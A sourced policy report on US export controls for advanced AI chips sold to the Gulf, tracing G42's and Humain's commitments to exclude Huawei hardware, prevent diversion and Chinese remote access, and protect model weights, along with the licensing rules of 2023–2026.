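# UAE and Saudi commitments to exclude Chinese hardware and secure US AI chips: G42 and Humain

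## How the United States controls AI chip sales to the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are both trying to become major suppliers of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), and neither can reach the scale it wants without American chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips that train and run large AI models, and the US government controls their export. To obtain these chips, the leading AI company in each country has promised to keep equipment from Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei, out of its systems and to accept American security conditions. Much of the detail of these commitments is unpublished.

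The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Peng Xiao is its chief executive, and its subsidiary Core42 runs the cloud business. G42 had close ties to China before it began making promises to Washington. Saudi Arabia launched the newer company, Humain, in May 2025 with Tareq Amin as chief executive. Salaam Gateway's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE, Saudi* identifies Humain as a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. A promise from either company has some state authority behind it but does not bind the state.

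### Licences, and who needs one

An export licence is US government permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licences. The seller submits an application describing the chips, the recipient and the end users. BIS consults other departments, then refuses or approves the application, often with conditions. US controls still apply after delivery, so sending a chip to another country, or transferring it to a different user in the same country, can require a further licence. This gives Washington leverage over data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. It also has leverage because the companies running them will want to buy more chips.

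The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into lettered groups, which partly determine whether a buyer needs a licence. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in group D:4, which exists because of concerns about missile technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for advanced AI chips bound for D:4 countries from 17 November 2023. Nvidia had already disclosed in August 2023 that the government had told it to seek licences for certain Middle Eastern customers.

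A second requirement, dating from the same day in November 2023, depends on who owns the buyer instead of where the chips are going. A company needs a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5), which includes China. A Chinese firm's Dubai office therefore needs a licence, just as its head office does. After exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

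### What changed on 13 May 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Gulf states were in a middle tier, which capped how much computing power each country could import. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, while President Trump was in Riyadh, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

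The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, although people often date its rescission to 13 May. Sales to Gulf buyers still required licences after the announcement, because BIS went on enforcing the requirement for D:4 countries as it had stood before January 2025. But the announcement ended the prospect of fixed caps, and with it any general formula for how many chips a Gulf country could have. Terms now had to be negotiated country by country and company by company. The administration at first promised a replacement rule, but Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that it no longer planned one, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports.

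BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips the same day. Ascend is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's processors, so a Gulf company would probably buy it if Washington refused it a licence. The guidance relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, US export law in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei's most advanced chips, including the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, had probably depended on American technology obtained or used without permission, so anyone who bought, used, financed or serviced them, in any country, risked a violation. In its first press announcement, BIS called any use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world a violation, but it soon softened this to a warning about risk.

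A Gulf company that promises not to buy Ascend chips gives up something that was already legally risky. It gives up more if it also promises to avoid Huawei's routers, storage or mobile network equipment, because the guidance dealt only with advanced computing chips.

BIS also announced a policy that day on the use of American chips. According to Covington, a licence may be needed when a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will train AI models for Chinese-headquartered parties and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy did not cover ordinary commercial training for Chinese customers.

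### Four promises that sound like one

The Gulf companies have made at least four separate promises rather than a single pledge to break with China, and a company can keep one while breaking another.

Excluding Chinese hardware means not buying or using equipment from Chinese suppliers. One concern is espionage, because a supplier that maintains the network around Nvidia processors may learn about the processors or the data passing through them. Another is commercial, because Huawei loses sales when a data centre uses American equipment. An inspector with access to the site could check whether a company keeps this promise by comparing its purchase records and inventory with the equipment in the racks. A promise that covers only new purchases leaves installed equipment in place, and a cloud company's promise does not bind the telecoms operator that connects it.

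Preventing physical diversion means keeping chips from passing to a user or country that was not authorised to have them. This is probably the easiest of the four to check, because chips have serial numbers, inspectors can count them, and a full GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne. BIS also has an export control officer stationed in the UAE to watch for diversion, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which says smuggling networks might exploit the country's dense transport links.

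But a Chinese company can also train a model on American chips by renting remote access to them. Denying Chinese customers that access addresses the risk, but counting the chips would not show whether it is being denied. An inspector would need customer records traced to the ultimate owner, contracts with resellers, and logs of how much each customer used. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) shows what such conditions can look like, though it covers chip sales to China itself. It requires the recipient to screen its customers, the applicant to list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and an independent laboratory to test every shipment. The Commerce Department has published no comparable conditions for G42 or Humain.

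Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If an American developer runs its best systems in the Gulf, their weights are stored on machines there. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and the thief may be an employee with no connection to any Chinese customer or supplier. The available evidence is indirect and comes from outside security audits, attempted break-ins by hired testers, and records of large outgoing transfers. Even a good result shows only that a theft would have been hard. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the abandoned diffusion rule, contained a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the bureau never enforced it and deleted the control category in November 2026. Protection of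 weights in the Gulf therefore depends mainly on licence conditions and private contracts.

### The authorisation of November 2025

The Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025, six months after the diffusion rule ended, according to Pietsch's (2025) Bloomberg report, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The limit is on computing power, so each could presumably buy a different mix of processors. A wire story carried by KFGO put the value of 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. Humain's allowance was a small fraction of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it said that day it planned to buy.

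The public text of the security terms is short. The department wrote that the approvals "are conditioned on both companies meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". The present tense suggests some details were still under discussion when the approval went out. BIS also committed to "monitor compliance on an ongoing basis".

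The statement does not mention Huawei, Chinese customers or model weights. The unpublished requirements may well cover all of them, and Morgan Lewis refers to UAE companies that built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion under earlier authorisations. But outsiders cannot tell from the statement which of the four promises became conditions of the sale. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised whether to publish the requirements as an issue for policymakers.

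### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, US export law mostly did not cover renting computing power to Chinese customers. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore often lawfully rent chips in the Gulf that they could not lawfully buy there.

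The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", when the supplier knows it will provide a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS will judge applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see.

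"Significant" has a numerical meaning: more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates each processor in a GB300 rack at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of

15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

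The threshold therefore works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 processors,

well under 1 per cent of what Commerce authorised for each company in 2025. Splitting a customer between buildings does not necessarily help, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

The rule lists five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The data-centre requirement still applies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, although neither is on the list. In the UAE, a July 2026 rule lets G42 and Core42 receive chips without a licence for now, but BIS wrote in it that this approval "does not overcome" the restrictions on end uses and end users in part 744 of the export regulations. That part includes the remote-access control (section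 744.24), so G42 can import the chips without a licence and still need one to let a large Chinese customer use them.

BIS had relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement to control sales of the most powerful chips to other Emirati buyers, but the November rule removes it. BIS presumably meant to keep the requirement for these buyers, since it describes its new requirements as coming "in addition to the current license requirements", but the rule's summary does not mention the UAE.

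Saudi Arabia had no equivalent of the July rule, and according to Morrison Foerster the November rule restores the licence requirement for D:4 countries. Humain needs a licence for the chips themselves, and BIS can include limits on customers in that licence. Section 744.24 also applies.

The US Commerce Department warned that it may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by downgrading their status under US export controls. The UAE received its upgrade only in July 2026.

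### A Chinese company asks to rent

Suppose a company registered in Dubai, with a parent in Shenzhen, asks a Gulf data centre to rent it 500 GB300 processors for three months to train a language model. The data centre contains no Huawei equipment.

The operator has kept its promise to exclude Chinese hardware, and agreeing to the request would not break it. Agreeing would not physically divert any chips either, because every processor would stay in its rack and an inspector counting them would find them all.

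Of the promises, the one on remote access covers this case, and the law now does too. The Dubai registration makes no difference because the test depends on the ultimate parent. The operator needs a licence because 500 processors come to 30 million TPP, well over the threshold, and the customer is training a language model, not running a recommender system. If the customer cut its request to 100 processors, or 6 million TPP, and the operator had no other such customers, section 744.24 would not require a licence. The May 2025 policy on military and weapons uses could still apply, as could a stricter promise. A company that has told Washington it will serve no Chinese customers would break that promise by renting one chip to such a customer, although the published rule would allow 200.

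The promise to protect model weights does not settle the request either, because the customer owns the weights it trains. The promise matters only if an American developer's models run in the same facility, in which case the operator has to keep the customer away from them.

If the request had arrived in October 2026, the operator could have accepted all 500 processors without a licence under section 744.24, because that section did not yet exist. Unless the training had a military or weapons purpose, the only restrictions would have been the operator's own commitments, and most of their terms are not public.

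## G42 gives up Chinese hardware and investments, 2023–2024

In its first five years, G42 built a large business with China. It ran data centres on Huawei equipment, held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and worked on Covid tests and vaccines with Chinese partners. It also wanted American technology, and by late 2023 it had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI. American officials had been telling the company privately that it could not keep both sets of partners, and the dispute became public in November 2023.

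### What worried Washington

On 27 November 2023 the New York Times reported that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. According to *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023), the newspaper relied on officials speaking on background and reported that the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao, G42's CEO. The Decoder reported that CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were among those who led the talks, and that sanctions had come up as a possibility. Officials feared that China could use G42 to gain access to advanced American AI technology, and perhaps to Americans' genetic data through donated Covid tests.

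Outsiders cannot check intelligence of this kind, but The Wire China searched company registers the same week and found two G42 subsidiaries in China. It also found a $10 billion investment fund, 42X, with a Shanghai office run by a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com.

In January, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Raimondo to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Listing would have made G42's supply of American technology depend on export licences. Gallagher argued, among other things, that Huawei could obtain cloud computing through G42 that US controls were meant to deny it. His letter only partly corroborates the New York Times article, because it cited that article as well as documents the committee had reviewed.

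In reply, G42 "categorically" denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*). It acknowledged partnerships with "some" Chinese entities and called them standard practice among global technology companies. This left much of the American complaint unanswered. Washington wanted G42 to stop running its data centres on Huawei equipment, which G42 could have done without any link to the Chinese military.

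### What Xiao committed G42 to

Xiao first responded in public two days after the article, at a conference in Abu Dhabi. He told the audience that he had not finished reading it but "did get the gist". He accepted responsibility for keeping American partners' data safe but made no promise about Chinese suppliers. He also disclaimed responsibility for customers. The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* quotes him as saying, "How they use it, you as a vendor cannot be held accountable." Five months later, G42 took nearly the opposite position when it agreed with Microsoft to check who its customers were.

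Another executive, Talal Al Kaissi, had already gone further than Xiao by telling the New York Times that G42 was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware".

Xiao made the best-known statement in a Financial Times interview in early December: "We cannot work with both sides." But *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) described a narrower commitment, in which G42 would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei and could not "do much more" with its previous Chinese partners. Taken literally, G42 was promising to stop buying Huawei hardware and stop expanding its Chinese partnerships, with no deadline. Al-Monitor took the same interview to mean that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Company under CIA investigation for possibly allowing China access to U.S.-designed supercomputer* noted that Xiao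 had not explicitly ruled out training new models on the Huawei machines G42 already had.

In February 2024, Xiao said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) that "all of our China investments that were previously made are already divested." He added that G42 therefore no longer needed a physical presence in China. In the published interview, he did not name the buyer or rule out new Chinese investments.

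By October 2024, he was defending the American restrictions. Asked at a technology fair in Dubai whether Washington was using chip export limits as leverage, he said that he understood the US position "in many ways" and that the UAE could guarantee the technology's security.

Xiao presented the break as a commercial decision, but G42 had also reached a private understanding with BIS in 2023. It agreed to reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). If they are right, this is probably the commitment that mattered most to Washington. Neither side has published it, so outsiders have to judge whether G42 kept its word from looser public statements by its chief executive, who had reason to make the break sound voluntary and complete.

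### The Huawei machines

In April 2024, Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reported that G42 would remove Huawei equipment from its systems. A month later, The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024), citing a Politico report, reported only that G42 had signalled "a willingness" to replace it.

The best evidence that G42 removed its Chinese hardware is in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on a research trip in October 2024. A G42 representative told the CSIS visitors that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei's. Microsoft officials said their own staff had visited G42 facilities and watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment.

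G42's break with Chinese hardware eventually went beyond new purchases, though how far is harder to say. A G42 representative admitted that a sizable portion of the equipment had already lost much of its value, which makes the sacrifice smaller than the headline figure. The eyewitnesses worked for a company that had invested in G42 and needed export licences for its projects there. The researchers toured a data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft, where they could learn little about what remained in older buildings. The UAE government also paid travel costs for some of the delegation, although the report is hardly flattering to its host. I am fairly confident that G42 removed Chinese equipment, but much less confident that it removed all of it.

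G42 replaced Huawei with several suppliers. It agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Microsoft's Azure cloud. To train large models, it relied on Cerebras, a California chipmaker, whose machines for G42 were in the United States. It also took on Qualcomm as a chip supplier, and its executives told the CSIS visitors that they didn't want customers to have to care whose chips they were using.

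The exclusion applied only to G42, not to the rest of the UAE. In February 2024, the month of Xiao's statement on investments, the state-owned telecoms operator e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centres. According to CSIS, e& held a 40 per cent stake as of 2021 in Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. G42's promise would not have prevented e& from buying Huawei equipment, though this does not show that any such equipment is near Microsoft's chips.

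CSIS also finds it suspicious that Beijing never complained publicly about the removal of Chinese equipment, since it has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. CSIS suggests there may have been a quiet agreement. That is possible, but China may also have seen little to gain from a quarrel with a large trading partner over ageing servers.

### Who took the Chinese holdings

A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had "willingly" divested its passive stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. In July 2024, Bloomberg (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42X, the fund that held G42's China portfolio. The fund had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com.

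Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also G42's parent. The holdings therefore left G42 but stayed with Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs G42. G42 referred Bloomberg's questions to the fund, which did not respond.

CSIS calls the fund's transfer to another company "more of a reorganization than true divestment", which seems right. The transfer helps a little if Washington was worried that G42's own managers had business reasons to please Chinese partners, but it changed almost nothing if the concern was that Sheikh Tahnoon's wider group had a financial interest in Chinese technology. Xiao's statement could still be literally true, since he spoke only of G42's investments.

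### Had G42 been moving away from China since 2022?

In its January 2024 denial, G42 claimed that since 2022 its policy in advanced technologies had been to side fully with American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies". The claim about American partners has some support. According to TheBlaze, Al Kaissi told the New York Times that talks with Microsoft about replacing G42's systems had begun in 2022.

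The second half does not fit the record. *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (Free Malaysia Today, March 2023) reports that G42 bought a ByteDance stake worth more than $100 million "in recent months". It did so through the 42X fund, which, according to EnterpriseAM, launched in 2022 and is headquartered in Shanghai. Even if a passive stake in a social media company is not engagement in advanced technology, buying Huawei's data-centre equipment is, and in December 2023 Xiao was still only promising to phase that out. At most, G42 started looking for an alternative in 2022.

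### Microsoft's $1.5 billion

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Microsoft (2024) described the security terms as a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the parties are G42 and Microsoft, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Each company gives assurances to its own government. No direct agreement between the two governments governed the transfer of sensitive technology, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today.

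The companies did not publish the agreement, but Microsoft executives described parts of it to Reuters. G42 must verify who is using Microsoft's technology, must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it, and must comply with US rules as they change. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London, and seize assets in many countries. CSIS, citing Semafor, adds that G42 may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries.

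This gave Microsoft the power to punish a breach of G42's promises outside the Emirati courts, which no named party had been able to do before. But Microsoft was also a G42 shareholder with a board seat, and G42 was about to become a large customer of its cloud. Microsoft would lose money and face awkward questions in Washington if it announced that G42 had cheated. The US government's role was looser. Smith called the provisions "informal", though he said one knew "pretty clearly" whether Raimondo approved of something. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing.

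The investment did not by itself bring any chips. A licence followed in September 2024 for a facility that Microsoft operated in the UAE, according to one of the unnamed sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Microsoft had to keep out anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, people from other countries under US arms embargoes, and those on the Entity List. The licence also prohibited training models for people from those countries. The US government was thus already restricting the use of chips in this facility well before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

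G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. CSIS's estimates for the three sites total 80,000 to 90,000 Nvidia H100 processors. In return for giving up its Huawei machines, G42 had received capital, a cloud partner and a place in Microsoft's expansion, but not control of the chips.

American officials were open about the connection with Huawei. Raimondo told the New York Times that on emerging technology "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". In June 2024, White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the effort to work with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" a positive development (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). The administration had held up the investment until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei equipment, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE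 and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

Bloomberg reported scepticism at the Pentagon that G42 would separate from China entirely. In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024) said they were uneasy partly because the UAE's president had just visited China and described AI as an area for deeper cooperation.

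### A break in one part of the economy

One Emirati official told the CSIS researchers that decoupling was the right word for sensitive technology, and that "in that isolated part of our economy, it must be done". Another called a complete break with China "anathema". On this view, the UAE had chosen a supplier for one industry without surrendering its sovereignty, and it remained free to deal with China in other industries. The government valued the UAE's non-oil trade with China at $82 billion in 2023.

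Xiao made a similar case on commercial grounds, telling the Financial Times that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain". Officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to drop Chinese AI technology because they believed the American product was better, so a Chinese supplier that caught up would weaken their reason for keeping the commitment. Microsoft executives thought the cost of switching clouds would deter the UAE from leaving, though CSIS doubted that it would stop a company with G42's resources.

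G42's Core42 software also addresses the worry about depending on an American cloud by encrypting data on Azure. The company says a foreign government using its legal powers over the cloud provider could obtain the data but not read it. But encryption could not stop Washington from refusing the next shipment of chips. Emirati officials complained about that risk, asking for stable rules and objecting to a licensing category that grouped them with "our crazy neighbors".

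### The missile report of October 2025

On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that G42 technology had reached Huawei, that US intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022, and that China had used the technology to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's unnamed sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

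FDD described the report as unconfirmed but still wanted an intelligence review, and suggested that the administration consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Neither FDD nor Middle East Eye includes a response from G42. In January 2024, 21 months before these specific claims appeared, the company had denied in general terms any link to China's military industry.

Even if the intelligence is accurate, it does not show that G42 broke the promises it made in 2023 and 2024, because the transfer took place in 2022 or earlier. Depending on the exact date, it could undermine the company's claim to have been disengaging from Chinese companies since 2022. It would also mean that American officials knew of a much more serious problem than old servers when they negotiated with G42 and encouraged Microsoft to invest. The Commerce Department approved the sale of advanced chips to G42 itself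 25 days after the report appeared.

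## The UAE's 2025 pledges and the 2026 chip rule

In May 2025 the Emirati government added its own promises to those G42 had made as a company in 2023 and 2024. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi that month, the two governments agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, protect American technology from diversion, and match its data-centre building at home with investment in the United States. In return it hoped to import several hundred thousand advanced AI chips a year.

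### What the framework contains

The official accounts summarise the framework without quoting its clauses. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* refers to "aligning regulatory standards and security protocols" but does not name the standards. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, was more specific about diversion, promising in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) that approved organisations would follow physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, outside validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". None of these accounts mentions Huawei.

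BIS confirmed the investment term in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), which says the UAE reaffirmed its commitment "to make matching investments in U.S. AI digital infrastructure buildout". Those investments would match a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, and planned to open 200 megawatts of it in 2026.

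According to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026), the UAE and its partners have committed to build 5.7 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, slightly more than the Abu Dhabi campus. The council also reports that the UAE is ahead of schedule on a broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. However, the council's estimate for the first year is just over $100 billion, less than the $140 billion an even pace would require.

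### 500,000 chips a year, or 35,000

The best-known figure in the deal, 500,000 chips a year, comes from a press report published on 13 May 2025, while talks were still going on. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) cited unnamed people who expected the UAE to import that many of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One fifth, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. The sources warned that the terms could change and did not know what security conditions would apply.

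An American official later nearly confirmed that a quota exists. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "obviously substantial" at a House hearing in February 2026, according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), which reposts a report by the Gulf business outlet AGBI.

The Commerce Department's approval of November 2025 gave G42 the equivalent of 35,000 chips, about a third of its reported share for one year and 7 per cent of the reported national total. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need 70,000 chips, and the whole campus needs

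(5,000 ÷ 100) × 35,000 = 1.75 million.

Three years of the reported quota would supply 1.5 million chips, so the press figure looks plausible as a plan for filling the campus. But in November G42 received permission for about 2 per cent of that total.

Even that took six months. In October 2025 the department approved chips for American companies operating in the UAE but not for G42. The first batch arrived in May 2026, a year after the framework. Al Otaiba did not say how many chips it contained.

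### The Regulated Technology Environment

To address American doubts, G42 houses US chips in a controlled system called the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says it developed the system under the guidance of the US and UAE governments and drew on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of G42's controls. G42 locks down the building and equips it only with hardware from Western countries, to avoid a Chinese back door. ("Western" must be a loose term here, since a Taiwanese company manufactures Nvidia's processors.) It keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems, which an attacker might enter through, and encrypts data to a US federal standard. It screens customers, workers and visitors,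 and bars Chinese nationals from working there. Once a customer's job is running, G42 monitors activity throughout the building, because a change in computing use might reveal that someone is training a model large enough to raise security concerns. The last step is the outside audit that Al Otaiba promised, which would presumably rely on these monitoring records.

G42 was promoting these measures while the Commerce Department was holding up its licences, so it had a strong incentive to describe them favourably. Semafor also reports that G42 built its UAE data centres "from the ground up" with Western hardware, which cannot be true of the older ones it had run on Huawei equipment. If it is true of the newer ones, the exclusion there is stricter than what Xiao promised in 2023, which was only to phase out purchases.

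In November, G42 (2025) described the environment as "approved under" the guidelines of the Commerce Department and BIS. That wording leaves open whether BIS itself inspected and approved it.

The State Department's account of a US-UAE working group meeting on 26 March 2026 is better evidence, because it comes from the American side. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the department calling the environment "already operational" and promising continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The two sides also agreed to deepen technical exchanges on export controls and investment screening, a rare public sign of work on the pledge to align their rules. But these statements do not show that the system is effective, and neither government released audit results with them.

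### What American officials can see

In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It also planned to track computing by the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Helberg called the plan a "pilot", as Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026), and told the House committee that it could give American policymakers "total transparency". He also called it voluntary.

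It is unclear how far along the system is. At the March meeting, the State Department described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy, on a page dating from August 2026 or later, describes G42 as "piloting" a system that gives "US partners" a real-time view. It does not say whether those partners are officials or companies, so American officials may not yet have that view. They do have the reports that G42 had to provide under its November 2025 approval, and BIS has its export control officer in the country.

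Even when the system is finished, counting tokens would show how much computing a customer uses but not who ultimately owns the customer. G42 would still have to establish ownership through screening. G42 would also run the system, so American officials would need an independent way to check whether G42 was leaving anything out.

In his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), Al Otaiba wrote of a "Gold Standard" for securing "AI models, chips, data and access", which covers at least models and possibly their weights. G42's published measures include access controls, staff screening and logging, which would all make it harder to steal weights, but G42 lists no measure specifically for protecting them, such as a limit on large outgoing transfers.

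### The rule of 10 July 2026

Two months after the first chips arrived, BIS stopped requiring licences for G42's purchases. It moved the UAE out of the groups for missile and chemical or biological weapons concerns and into group A:5, which includes many of America's close allies. Unlike those allies, the UAE received the main benefits only for approved entities. According to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), exporters must verify that the final recipient and every end user are approved, as well as the purchaser.

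| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under a licence exception | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| Other companies, unless BIS approves them | No | No | Not applicable |

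The licence exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers some military items, satellites and industrial equipment. The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoon, still needs licences, although BIS wrote that it intends to review applications involving MGX favourably. The rule does not cap the number of chips, so G42 is no longer limited to 35,000.

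In the Federal Register, BIS gave G42 and Core42 about nine months, until 6 April 2027, to "become U.S. companies." If they miss the deadline, they will not necessarily lose access, but they will have to apply to keep their approved status. The commerce secretary would then have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

Becoming a US company might not be enough for G42 to keep the approval either. Under the regulation, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and there is no exemption for G42 if it becomes American. BIS also did not define "U.S. companies", which could mean companies with American headquarters, registration or owners.

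BIS cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion when it explained the upgrade, but it put more weight on the military partnership and Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule is therefore weak evidence that G42 had passed a security test.

### Where the pledges are recorded

The published rule contains no ban on Huawei equipment and no condition on protecting model weights. G42 could install Huawei storage beside its Nvidia processors without breaching the rule, though that would break its pledge. Any binding promise would have to be elsewhere, such as in the May 2025 framework, the terms of earlier licences, the agreement with Microsoft or a private assurance. This fits the administration's general practice, which Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes as imposing security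 and customer-screening requirements country by country or case by case.

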